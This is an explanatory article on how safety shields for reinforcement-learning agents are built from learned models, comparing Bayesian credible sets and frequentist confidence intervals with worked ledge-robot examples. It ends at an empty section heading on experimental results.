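# Bayesian and frequentist confidence for safety shields built on learned models

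## What is a shield, and why does a learned model need a statement of confidence?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent, which might steer a drone or play a game, takes an action, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it learns behaviour that earns a high total reward. The agent has to try an action to find out what it does, and some actions end in a crash. A shield is a component that blocks actions that carry too much risk of breaking a stated safety rule, both during and after training, and lets the agent choose among the rest.

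*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to fit a shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, while a post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Either way, engineers compute the shield from a safety rule and a model of the environment, without regard to the reward. The resulting guarantee holds only relative to that model, so if the model leaves out wind, the shield does not protect against it. This limitation is tolerable when engineers have written the model from well-understood physics, but much less so when the model is learned from the agent's own early experience.

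### From a safety rule to a bad state

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Safety rules can be more complicated than a list of forbidden places. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a valve that, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. They write such rules in the safety fragment of linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". This fragment contains the rules whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Standard algorithms translate such a rule into a small automaton that tracks events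 as they happen and enters a failure state when the rule is violated. Engineers then pair each state of the environment with each state of the automaton ("valve open, two seconds elapsed"), so that the combined state includes any history the rule depends on. Every safety rule then becomes a requirement never to reach a bad state.

### The risk of an action

A robot is crossing a ledge. The model has three states: on the ledge, safely on the far side, and at the bottom, which is the bad state. The robot can run or creep. Running gets it across at once but has a 5% chance of a slip. Creeping is safer per step but may leave the robot on the ledge.

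Let V(h, s) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state within h steps from state s, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible. V is 1 in a bad state, and with no steps left it is 0 everywhere else. Every other value follows by working backwards from there:

V(h, s, a) = sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) · V(h − 1, s′)

V(h, s) = the smallest V(h, s, a) over all actions a

The first line gives the risk of taking action a now and being as careful as possible later. For the robot on the ledge the recursion yields these numbers:

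| Action | Falls | Stays on ledge | Gets across | Risk, 1 step | Risk, 2 steps | Risk, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Creep | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1% | 1.39% | 1.54% |

The two-step violation probability for creeping is 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.01, because a robot that is still on the ledge has to creep again. A shield compares these probabilities with the risk threshold theta, the largest violation probability it should allow. With a horizon of three steps, it permits creeping and blocks running if theta is 3%, but permits both if theta is 5%.

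Over an infinite horizon, even a tiny risk per step adds up to near-certain failure, so a shield with that horizon could block almost everything. A shield also needs a fallback for states in which no action passes. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) let the agent take any action whose risk is within a small margin of the safest one available. Their threshold, like the one in the ledge example, applies to each decision separately, so it does not cap the total risk of a run. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) aim to close this gap in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*.

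Alshiekh and colleagues used deterministic shields, which ruled out any action after which the environment could force a violation, however improbable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) instead computed violation probabilities on an MDP. They estimated the behaviour of the other moving agents by normalising observed counts, then treated the estimates as exact. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) obtained a strict guarantee on total risk, provided the safety-relevant probabilities are available in advance. Work on shields with an explicit margin of error for learned probabilities is more recent, much of it from 2026.

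### The learning loop

Brorholt and colleagues' algorithm shows how a loop can develop a shield and its model together. The designers supply the MDP's graph, meaning which transitions are possible, but not the transition probabilities.

1. The agent takes an action and the environment moves to a new state.
2. The program adds one to the count for that combination of state, action and next state, and the agent updates its policy.
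3. After a set number of episodes (1,000 by default) the program re-estimates the transition probabilities from the counts.
4. It recomputes the shield from the new estimate, and the agent carries on under the new shield.

Each shield affects the data used to build the next one. An action that the shield blocks produces no new counts, so a shield that starts out cautious can remain cautious about harmless actions. Brorholt and colleagues saw this happen. To counter it, they let the agent pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of steps, which provides information about blocked actions but adds some unshielded risk.

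### Why a single best guess is not enough

The simplest estimate of a transition probability is the observed share, slips divided by tries. Let q be the true probability of a slip when running, here 5%, and n the number of tries. The chance of seeing no slips in n = 20 tries is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. The estimate of q is then zero, so the recursion assigns running a risk of zero and the shield permits it at any theta. The chance of seeing no slips drops below 5% only at 59 tries.

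One bad estimate also distorts others. If running looks riskless, then being on the ledge looks riskless too, because the recursion assumes that the agent will take the safest action from there. The computed three-step risk of creeping drops from 1.54% to 1%, and every action elsewhere that might lead to the ledge looks safer than it is. Because the recursion takes a minimum over actions, it tends to select those whose risk the data understate by chance, and a large model will have many of them. Among a hundred independent actions, each with a true slip rate of 5% and tried twenty times, about 36 will show no slips.

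More data will eventually correct the estimate of zero, but the first evidence against it is a fall, which the shield was meant to prevent. Overestimates can last longer. If the robot slips once in its first five runs, the estimate is 20% and the shield blocks running. If the agent always obeys the shield, it never runs again, so no new data can lower the estimate.

Smoothing the estimate removes the zero but doesn't solve the problem. One of Brorholt and colleagues' estimators gives each possible outcome a prior weight w. After twenty clean runs with two possible outcomes, their formula gives a slip probability of 0 for w = 1, about 4.5% for w = 2 and about 24% for w = 10. These differences come entirely from w. A point estimate also doesn't show how uncertain it is. With w = 1, the estimate is the same after zero slips in 20 tries as after zero slips in 20,000. *Robust Shielding for Safe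 Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) abandons point estimates for this reason, and its experiments include shields built on point estimates that miss the required safety level.

### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

A shield built on a learned model involves two different probabilities of something going wrong, and designers often set both to a figure such as 5%.

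Theta concerns chance in the environment. Suppose we know the slip probability is exactly 5%. The robot will still fall in about one run out of twenty, and more data won't change that. The standard name for this is aleatoric uncertainty, which is also the term used in the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024).

Delta, the confidence error, is the probability that the statement about the model ("q lies between these two numbers") is false. It concerns ignorance about the environment, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Data reduce this uncertainty, so for a fixed delta, the interval narrows as the counts grow.

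The practical difference is in how the failures cluster. Suppose a thousand robots each gather their own data on an identical ledge and build their own shields by a procedure with theta and delta both at 5%. A robot with a correct interval may still fall in up to 5% of the crossings its shield permits, and these falls are scattered at random. We should also expect up to fifty robots to have drawn misleading data and to hold an interval that misses the true q. For those robots, the 5% limit on risk is not guaranteed. Some of their intervals may err on the cautious side, but a robot whose interval is too low repeats the mistake at every crossing until it corrects its estimate.

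A full safety claim therefore needs both numbers, as in "with confidence at least 1 − delta, the risk is at most theta." "The robot is 95% safe" could describe either the risk or the confidence. Notation also varies between papers. Könighofer and colleagues write epsilon for the risk threshold, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write p and use delta for the confidence itself, so a high delta is good. Jansen and colleagues use delta as a factor for comparing an action with the safest alternative, which is unrelated to confidence.

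### Planning against the worst model in a set

To use delta, the model has to allow for more than one possible transition function, so a robust MDP replaces the exact transition probabilities with an ambiguity set, a collection of transition functions any of which might be the true one. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the idea to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. In an interval MDP, the most common version in shielding, each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound, and the probabilities out of each state and action must still sum to one.

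The risk recursion needs one change. An imagined adversary now picks the probabilities from the set, after the agent has picked its action, so as to make a violation as likely as possible:

W(h, s, a) = the largest value, over all P in the set for (s, a), of the sum over s′ of P(s′) · W(h − 1, s′)

W(h, s) = the smallest W(h, s, a) over all actions a

For intervals, the adversary's best choice takes only a few lines of arithmetic, which Suilen and colleagues set out. Suppose the data on creeping give a probability of 0.005 to 0.02 for falling, 0.30 to 0.50 for staying on the ledge and 0.50 to 0.70 for getting across. The adversary first assigns each outcome its lower bound, which leaves 0.195 to distribute. Falling is the worst outcome, so it is raised first, to its limit of 0.02. The remaining 0.18 goes to the next worst, staying on the ledge, which rises to 0.48, and getting across stays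 at 0.50. The recursion then gives creeping a worst-case risk of 2% over one step, 2.96% over two and 3.42% over three.

After twenty clean tries at running, a reasonable interval for the slip probability is from just above zero to 0.14, since even a 14% slip probability would produce such a record about one time in twenty. The worst-case risk is 14%, so the shield blocks running despite the clean record. With these intervals and a theta of 3%, it also blocks creeping, although the true risk is only 1.54%, and the robot must use the fallback rule until more data narrow the intervals. Brorholt and colleagues also test an optimistic shield, which uses the most favourable probabilities in the set instead of the least favourable. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the pessimistic shield blocks it and the optimistic one allows it. The optimistic shield helps exploration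 but gives up the guarantee.

If the true probabilities lie in the set, the adversary could have chosen them, so the worst-case risk W is at least as large as the true risk V at every state and for every action. Any action that passes the test on W would therefore also pass it on V. If the set contains the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − delta, the test on W is sound with at least that probability. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this argument to a fixed batch of data. Its intervals simultaneously contain all the true transition probabilities with a stated confidence, and the shield uses the worst case within them.

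The recursion depends on a further assumption, rectangularity, under which the adversary may choose transition probabilities separately for each state and action. Without it, the computation is NP-hard in general and, in practice, intractable for large models. The assumption can add pessimism. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) illustrates this with a small MDP in which one action leads from the start to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, while a second action has these probabilities swapped. If p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, an agent that alternates between the actions reaches the good state half the time on average, whatever p is. A rectangular adversary can set p to 0.3 for one action and 0.7 for the other, which leaves the agent with a 30% chance of reaching the good state on both. For a shield, this error is on the safe side, but it reduces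 the agent's freedom.

There are two main ways to get the set of models. The Bayesian way starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments, updates it with the counts to get a posterior, and takes a set of models that holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability. The frequentist way chooses a procedure for turning counts into intervals and proves that, whatever the true probabilities are, the intervals will contain them in at least 95% of repetitions. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) offers a choice between intervals that shift step by step from a prior range as counts arrive and intervals with a frequentist "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues use both kinds in the same shield and note that only the PAC intervals have a guarantee from finite data, although both kinds converge on the true probabilities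 if the agent keeps visiting every transition. The worst-case recursion is the same for both, so you can't tell from the finished shield whether its 95% is Bayesian or frequentist.

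## What does a credible set promise, and what does a confidence set promise?

The frequentist 95% is a probability over the datasets that a fixed environment could have produced, while the Bayesian 95% is a probability over the environments that could have produced the observed data. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) draws this distinction for robust MDPs.

Let D be the data and C(D) the set that a program computes from them. With a single unknown probability q, the two promises are:

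Confidence set: for every q, P(C(D) contains q | q) ≥ 1 − delta

Credible set: for every D, P(C(D) contains q | D) ≥ 1 − delta, under the stated prior

The probability in the first line is the coverage, the share of repeated data sets from one environment for which the set contains the truth. A confidence set must reach its stated coverage in every environment, though it may miss the truth on some data sets. A credible set must instead contain the truth with the stated posterior probability given each data set, which still allows it to miss in some environments.

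Petrik and Russell prove one safety theorem for confidence sets and one for credible sets. In both, with probability at least 1 − delta, every policy's true return is at least its return under the worst model in the set. The theorem for confidence sets conditions on the true model, while the one for credible sets conditions on the data. Likewise, when a shield tests the worst-case risk W, the 1 − delta is a probability over data sets if the shield uses a confidence set, and over environments if it uses a credible set.

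### Two hundred trials without a failure

Suppose an agent has tried an action 200 times with no failure, and the designer wants an upper bound on q with delta at 5%. The designer fixed the number of trials in advance and looks at the data once. (Repeated looks would undermine the frequentist bound, since each look is another chance to be wrong.)

The usual interval based on the normal approximation is useless here. Its width depends on the estimated standard error, which is zero after a clean record, so the interval shrinks to a single point. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns of this problem in language model testing. It also reports that nominal 95% intervals of this kind cover the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 observations, so calling an interval frequentist does not guarantee that it achieves its stated coverage.

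The Clopper-Pearson method is exact. Its one-sided upper bound is the value of q at which 200 trials would produce no failures 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − q)^200 = 0.05. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) notes that the method guarantees coverage for all parameter values but usually gives wide intervals.

The Bayesian bound usually starts from a Beta(a, b) prior, whose density is proportional to q^(a − 1) · (1 − q)^(b − 1). After 200 clean trials, the posterior is Beta(a, b + 200). When a = 1, the posterior probability that q exceeds u is (1 − u)^(b + 200), and the bound is the value of u that makes this probability 5%.

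| Method | Equation for the bound u | Upper bound on q |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | (1 − u)^200 = 0.05 | 1.49% |
| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | (1 − u)^201 = 0.05 | 1.48% |
| Informative prior, Beta(1, 99) | (1 − u)^299 = 0.05 | 1.00% |

In the exponents, the uniform prior counts as one extra clean trial, and the informative prior, with a mean of 1%, counts as 99 extra clean trials that nobody ran. With theta at 1.1%, a shield that uses the informative prior permits the action after 200 clean trials, while one that uses the Clopper-Pearson bound blocks it until there have been 271.

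Now suppose the true q is 1.2%. The chance of 200 clean trials is then 0.988^200, or 8.9%, and the informative bound after those trials is 1.00%, which is too low. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.58%, so the bound is too low only when all 200 trials are clean. A bound with a stated error of 5% is therefore wrong 8.9% of the time in this environment. The Clopper-Pearson bound is never below 1.49%, so it is never wrong here.

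The informative bound does worse in environments that its prior treats as unlikely. If q is 5%, the bound is too low whenever the agent fails eight times or fewer, which happens in about 33% of data sets. The uniform prior does far better at these small values of q, although its guarantee is not exact either. When q is just above 1.48%, its bound is too low 5.08% of the time.

Coverage suffers most when the prior rules out the true value. If a designer is certain that q is at most 1% and builds that into the prior, the credible set has zero coverage when the true q is 1.2%, however much data the designer collects.

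### Why the average is still 95%

Suppose 10,000 robots, each in its own environment, have failure probabilities q that follow the Beta(1, 99) distribution, and each robot tries the action 200 times. About 3,311 of them will have no failures. By Bayes' rule, the values of q within this group follow the posterior, Beta(1, 299), so 5% of the group, about 166 robots, should have a q above the bound of 1.00%. Robots with one failure have a different posterior and bound, but 5% of them should also have a q above their bound. The same holds for every other number of failures, so the overall error rate should be 5% too.

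Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, prove the general result for physicists who set limits on rare processes. Write x for the observed count. Averaging the coverage over the prior means adding up over both q and x, and the order of the two operations doesn't matter:

average coverage = integral over q of coverage(q) · prior(q)

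= sum over x of P(x) · P(C(x) contains q | x)

= (1 − delta) · sum over x of P(x) = 1 − delta

Of the same 10,000 robots, about 63% have a true q below 1.00%, where the bound can't miss. All the misses occur among the other 37%, which are in the riskier environments. Their bounds miss 13.5% of the time on average, which makes the miss rate 5% across all the robots.

The same pattern appears under another prior. In *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion*, Lei and Si (2025) computed the coverage of 95% credible intervals under a prior centred on a proportion of one half. The intervals reached 95% coverage only for true proportions between roughly 0.24 and 0.75. When all proportions were weighted equally, instead of according to the prior, average coverage was 81% with five observations and 88% with fifty. The failure probabilities relevant to a shield are near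 zero, well outside the range where these intervals reached 95% coverage.

In one experiment, Bowyer and colleagues drew true values from a uniform distribution and found that credible intervals with a uniform prior had good coverage. The averaging result guarantees this whenever the simulation draws true values from the same prior that the interval uses, so the experiment provides no evidence about coverage at any one true value.

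### Which promise is worth having?

The case for Bayesian methods is strongest when environments come from a known population. If a company has records from thousands of similar robots, the prior describes frequencies that the company can check, and ignoring the prior discards information.

Suppose the fleet's failure probabilities follow a Beta(5, 95) distribution, with a mean of 5%. Out of 10,000 robots, about 37 will complete 200 trials without a failure, and about 20 of those will have a q above the Clopper-Pearson bound of 1.49%. The frequentist promise still holds, because the method errs on at most 5% of all data sets. But an engineer who sees one of these clean records and concludes that q is below 1.49% will be wrong more often than right. The posterior accounts for the fact that most clean records in this fleet are partly luck.

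People often mistake the 95% of a confidence procedure for the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) call this the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, and the Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?* traces it back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman's introduction of confidence interval theory.

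The Psychonomic Society's *When you could be sure that the submarine is yellow* discusses an example from the same paper. A ten-metre submarine has a hatch at its midpoint and releases two bubbles from random points along its length. The stretch between the bubbles contains the hatch half the time, so it is a 50% confidence interval. But if the bubbles are more than five metres apart, they must be on opposite sides of the hatch, so the interval certainly contains it. If they are a few centimetres apart, it almost certainly does not. A credible interval takes the distance between the bubbles into account.

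*Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (2021) gives a condition for applying the stated confidence to an interval already computed. The condition is that no feature of the data, such as the spacing of the bubbles, identifies a subset of cases in which the coverage is predictably different. If such a feature exists, anyone who notices it can profit by betting at odds set by the stated confidence.

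The frequentist case is strongest when there is no population on which to base a prior. If a robot is the first of its kind on a ledge that nobody has surveyed, its q is a fixed number, and a Beta(1, 99) prior is only somebody's opinion about it. The Clopper-Pearson bound errs at most 5% of the time whether q is 0.01% or 10%, and a sceptic who rejects the designer's prior can still accept the bound. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman method of confidence intervals* describes this independence from prior information as the method's advantage. Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, go further and say the Bayesian view is arguably viable only if the truth is a random draw from the prior, although they also show how to turn a posterior into a set with guaranteed coverage.

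Coverage by itself is a weak requirement. Kirschner and colleagues point out that a program could ignore the data, pick a random 95% of all possible models and still have a valid confidence set. Heinrich and colleagues mention procedures that have the right coverage overall but sometimes return an empty interval, which is certain to be wrong. Designers therefore also need sets that are small and sensible for the data they have. Because counts are whole numbers, coverage jumps as q changes, so an exact method, whose coverage never falls below 95%, has to exceed 95% for some values of q.

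Even with a well-founded fleet prior, the relevant guarantee depends on whose safety is at stake. An operator responsible for all 10,000 robots may accept an average error rate of 5%, but someone who works beside one robot at an unusually slippery site faces a higher rate. Lei and Si describe the equivalent problem in public health, where credible intervals can have the right coverage across all counties together but the wrong coverage for a particular county. For a claim about one true environment, the frequentist guarantee is the relevant one unless there is good reason to treat that environment as a typical draw from the prior.

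### When the two agree

With enough data, the choice often stops mattering. If the agent fails 240 times in 20,000 attempts, the Clopper-Pearson bound and the bound from the Beta(1, 99) prior are both about 1.33%, because the prior's 99 imaginary trials have little effect compared with 20,000 real ones.

The general result is the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, which Fischer (2025), in *Early Highlights in the History of the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, summarises roughly as follows: with a large sample, the posterior is approximately normal whatever the prior. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, explains the consequence for coverage. In a smooth model with a fixed, finite number of parameters and many independent observations, the posterior's spread around its mean matches the spread of the maximum likelihood estimate around the truth.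 A 95% credible set then has coverage of about 95%, and a 95% confidence set has a posterior probability of about 95%.

The theorem requires the prior to be smooth and positive around the true value, and the true value not to be at the edge of the possible range, which rules out a q of exactly zero. Rare failures also slow the approach to normality, because it depends on the number of failures as well as the number of trials. After 200 trials without a failure, the posterior is still highest at zero and falls away on only one side, so it is far from normal.

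Freedman adds that the data outweigh the prior only when the sample is large relative to the number of parameters. This condition is hard for a shield to meet. An MDP with 1,000 states and four actions has 4,000 transition distributions to estimate. A million steps, spread evenly, would give each distribution 250 trials, barely more than the 200-trial example had, and a learning agent doesn't spread its steps evenly.

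### When more data do not help

A weaker property is consistency, which means that the posterior converges on the truth as data accumulate. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that with finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior is consistent as long as the prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the true probabilities. In an MDP with finitely many states, taking an action in a given state is like rolling a die whose faces are the possible next states. Under such a prior, the posterior over the transition probabilities is therefore consistent, provided that the agent keeps trying the action in that state.

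For a die with infinitely many faces, however, the posterior can converge on a false distribution even if the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth. Freedman (1963) showed this in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*. In the version that Diaconis and Freedman recount, the truth is a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, but the posterior concentrates ever more tightly around parameter 3/4. At any time the data cover only finitely many faces, while the posterior assigns probabilities to all of them. If the prior is strongly biased about the faces not yet seen, the data never overcome that bias.

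This is compatible with an older theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob, by which the posterior converges for almost every true environment, because "almost every" is relative to the prior. The exceptions have prior probability zero, but there may be a great many of them. Freedman called Doob's result completely satisfactory if nature draws the environment from a known distribution, as with the fleet. If the environment is fixed and the prior was chosen merely for convenience, the designer needs to know which environments are the exceptions.

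The 1963 prior was contrived, and Bayesians objected that nobody would use it. Diaconis and Freedman responded with an example closer to practice: estimating a fixed quantity from measurements with random errors of unknown distribution. They used a normal prior for the quantity and, for the error distribution, a standard Dirichlet prior centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. For certain symmetric error distributions with three peaks, the estimate never converges to the true value. It ends up near one of two wrong values, one on each side of the true value, with a probability of about one half for each. The posterior in effect treats the errors as Cauchy, and under that assumption the two wrong values fit the data better than the true one. The ordinary mean or median would have converged to the true value.

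One way to avoid this problem is to restrict the list of models. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that rejects actions if a plausible but cautious theory of the world predicts too much harm. The paper assumes a countable list of distinct theories, with positive prior weight on the true one. Doob's exceptions have total prior weight zero, so they cannot include the true theory. With independent observations from a fixed distribution, the posterior converges on the true theory, and after some finite number of observations the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The argument doesn't establish how many observations that takes, and it fails for uncountable sets of theories, which include ordinary models with continuous parameters. Such models need conditions like those in the Bernstein-von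 Mises theorem.

Consistency still doesn't guarantee coverage. Freedman (1999) studied an infinite list of unknown quantities, each observed with normal noise. The Bayes estimate converges on the truth, but at any given sample size the posterior misstates how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth. According to *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016), the coverage of credible sets in a standard model of this type can tend to zero as the data grow.

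Later work is more encouraging. *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* (2013) proves that suitably constructed credible sets have good coverage once a class of "inconvenient truths" is excluded. A designer who relies on this result has to assume that the environment is not one of those truths.

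## How is a shield with a frequentist guarantee built from counts?

An MDP with finitely many states has finitely many unknown probabilities, so a designer can do without a prior and put a confidence interval around each one. The method comes from statistical model checking, which simulates a system in order to estimate how likely it is to break a rule. It has five steps:

1. Count how often the agent tried each action in each state (n) and how often each next state followed (k).
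2. Choose a total confidence error delta and divide it among the transitions.
3. Compute an interval for each transition probability from k, n and that transition's share of delta.
4. Run the worst-case recursion for W on the resulting interval MDP.
5. Admit the actions whose worst-case risk is at most theta and block the rest.

The recursion accepts any intervals, good or bad, so the guarantee depends on how the designer computes them and divides delta.

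### The price of covering every transition

Suppose an MDP has 400 states with four actions each, and every action has three possible next states, for a total of 4,800 transitions. If the interval for each transition probability had up to a 10% chance of missing the true value, we should expect up to 480 misses, and a single miss can cause a shield to fail.

The standard remedy is the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances. The events don't have to be independent, which is useful here because the three intervals for an action share the same data. With a total delta of 0.1, each interval gets an error probability of tau = 0.1/4,800, or about 0.002%. All 4,800 intervals then hold at the same time with a probability of at least 90%.

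The simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality. It is centred on the observed frequency k/n and extends the same distance on both sides:

half-width = sqrt( ln(2/tau) / (2n) )

For a half-width of 0.05, n must be at least ln(96,000)/0.005, or about 2,300 visits to each state-action pair. A half-width of 0.01 requires about 57,000. With 1,600 pairs, the totals are 3.7 million and 92 million steps, which are enough only if the agent spreads its visits evenly across the pairs.

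The required precision accounts for most of these visits. Even a single interval with an error probability of 10% would need 600 visits for a half-width of 0.05. A model with ten times as many transitions would need only about 460 more visits per pair, because tau appears inside a logarithm, but halving the width quadruples the number of visits.

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, say the usual practice in their field is to apply Hoeffding's inequality with delta split equally, and they call such methods "quite naive". With better statistics and a smarter use of the model's structure, they reduced the number of samples in their experiments by up to two orders of magnitude. They could not establish that one bound from earlier verification work was correct.

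Hoeffding's half-width is the same whether an outcome never occurs or occurs half the time, although the frequency of a rare outcome varies much less. The Clopper-Pearson method, which gave the one-sided bound after 200 clean trials, takes this into account. Its two-sided form is:

lower bound = Beta⁻¹(tau/2; k, n − k + 1), or 0 if k = 0

upper bound = Beta⁻¹(1 − tau/2; k + 1, n − k), or 1 if k = n

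Beta⁻¹(x; a, b) is the point below which a Beta(a, b) distribution has a share x of its probability. The Beta distribution is only a computing device here and involves no prior. After a clean record, the upper bound simplifies to 1 − (tau/2)^(1/n). With the same tau as before, the two methods need these numbers of visits without a failure:

| Upper bound on the failure probability | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
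|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,295 | 224 |
| 1% | 57,361 | 1,142 |

Clopper-Pearson reduces the number of visits needed by only about a fifth for outcomes that occur about half the time. The reduction is greatest for rare failures, which are mostly what a shield has to prevent.

Another option is to bound the whole distribution over next states at once. An L1 ambiguity set contains every distribution within a radius psi of the observed frequencies, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, give the standard frequentist radius for S states and A actions:

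psi = sqrt( (2/n) · ln(S · A · 2^S / delta) )

Within this set, the adversary can move a probability of psi/2 from the best next state to the worst, so a radius of 0.1 is comparable to a half-width of 0.05. With 400 states, that radius requires about 57,000 visits per state-action pair because of the term 2^S. If the designer knows that each action has only three possible next states, 2^S becomes 2^3 and about 2,350 visits are enough. L1 sets are therefore competitive only when actions have few possible next states.

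### Transitions that nobody has seen

The count of 4,800 transitions is based on the designer knowing which next states are possible. If the designer does not know this, any state could follow any action, and the union bound has to cover 400 × 400 × 4 = 640,000 transitions. This raises the Hoeffding requirement only from about 2,300 visits to about 3,300.

Zero counts are a more serious problem. After 2,295 visits in which an action never led to the bad state, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound for that transition is still 0.71%. The adversary can give the transition this probability at every step, which produces a worst-case risk of 51% over 100 steps and 99.9% over 1,000. With an infinite horizon, the shield would block everything, because more data would lower the bound but never to zero. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský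 and Weininger, 2019) states that nobody can analyse rules with an unbounded horizon without any information about the system.

Designers usually supply this information by assuming either that the graph is known, so that impossible transitions have a probability of exactly zero, or that every transition that exists has at least a minimum probability, p_min. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the second assumption. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of the next states already observed add up to more than 1 − p_min, another transition would bring the total above 1, so the program can rule it out within the confidence error.

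This test can require many visits. With p_min = 1% and the 640,000 conceivable transitions, an action that always leads to the same state passes after 1,629 visits, but one with two equally likely next states needs about 275,000, because the slack in both lower bounds has to fit within the 1%. A direct calculation requires fewer visits. A transition with a probability of at least 1% has less than a one in ten million chance of staying unseen for 1,629 visits, however many other next states there are.

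Ashok and colleagues call p_min a relatively light assumption in many realistic settings, such as chemical reaction systems, where bounds on the reaction rates are typically known. The assumption is harder to defend for a safety shield, because the most worrying transitions are often rare and nobody has modelled them. If a ledge gives way once in 10,000 crossings and the designer has set p_min to 1%, the program may delete that transition from the model, and the guarantee no longer applies.

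### A budget for the whole run

A shield that tests each decision separately can admit many small risks that add up. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this with a violation budget, which starts at theta and which the shield updates at every step. When the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, it also assigns a budget b(s′) to each possible next state. This budget must be at least as large as the worst-case risk from s′ under the most careful behaviour. For a single action, the assignment must also satisfy:

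the largest value, over all P in the set, of the sum over s′ of P(s′) · b(s′) ≤ the current budget

For a mixture, the left-hand side is the average over the actions in it.

In the earlier ledge example, the robot's safest action is creeping. The worst case within its intervals was a probability of 0.02 for falling, 0.48 for staying on the ledge and 0.50 for getting across. If the robot creeps until it is across, its worst-case risk v satisfies v = 0.02 + 0.48v, so v is 3.85%. In this example, theta is 5% and the far side has further hazards, all avoidable.

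The robot can creep with 1.15 percentage points to spare. The implementation distributes this surplus by adding the same margin to the minimum budget of every next state, capped at 100%. A fall already has a budget of 100%, so only the other two outcomes receive the margin, which is 1.18 points. The robot's new budget is 5.02% if it stays on the ledge, and if it gets across it has 1.18% left for the hazards beyond. The worst-case average is 0.02 × 100% + 0.48 × 5.02% + 0.50 × 1.18% = 5%. A budget can rise along one branch, as it does here from 5% to 5.02%, provided the worst-case average doesn't exceed the current budget.

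By the soundness theorem, any policy that obeys the shield breaks the rule with a total probability of at most theta, whatever the adversary does. As with the test on W, this limit carries over to the true MDP if the set contains the true probabilities, because the adversary could then choose them. The limit therefore holds in the true MDP with confidence at least 1 − delta.

The proof also allows the shield to ignore details that don't affect safety. In the Pacman experiment, the remaining coins can have up to 2^28 configurations, but the shield only needs the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, which give 4,624 states. The learned set only needs to contain the true probabilities of this smaller model.

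The two error probabilities still add up. If theta and delta are both 5%, a designer who collects data, builds a shield and runs it once has up to a 9.75% chance of seeing a violation. That is the 5% chance that the set misses the truth, plus 5% of the remaining 95%.

A shield that blocked every action would also be safe, so the paper also proves a near-optimality result, which limits how much less reward the best shielded policy can collect than the best safe policy on the true MDP. The loss depends on how loosely the program has computed the worst-case risk and how far the models in the learned set are from the true MDP. Both errors shrink with more computation and data. The theorem requires some policy to be safe by a margin even in the worst case.

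The result is weak as a practical estimate. One version multiplies the model error by a bound on how long a run takes to settle into safety or failure. The general-purpose value for this bound is N / p_min^N, where N is the number of combined states of the environment and the rule's automaton. With ten such states and a p_min of 0.1, that is 10^11 steps. The theorem is better read as showing that the shield becomes no more restrictive than necessary in the limit.

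### What the experiments found

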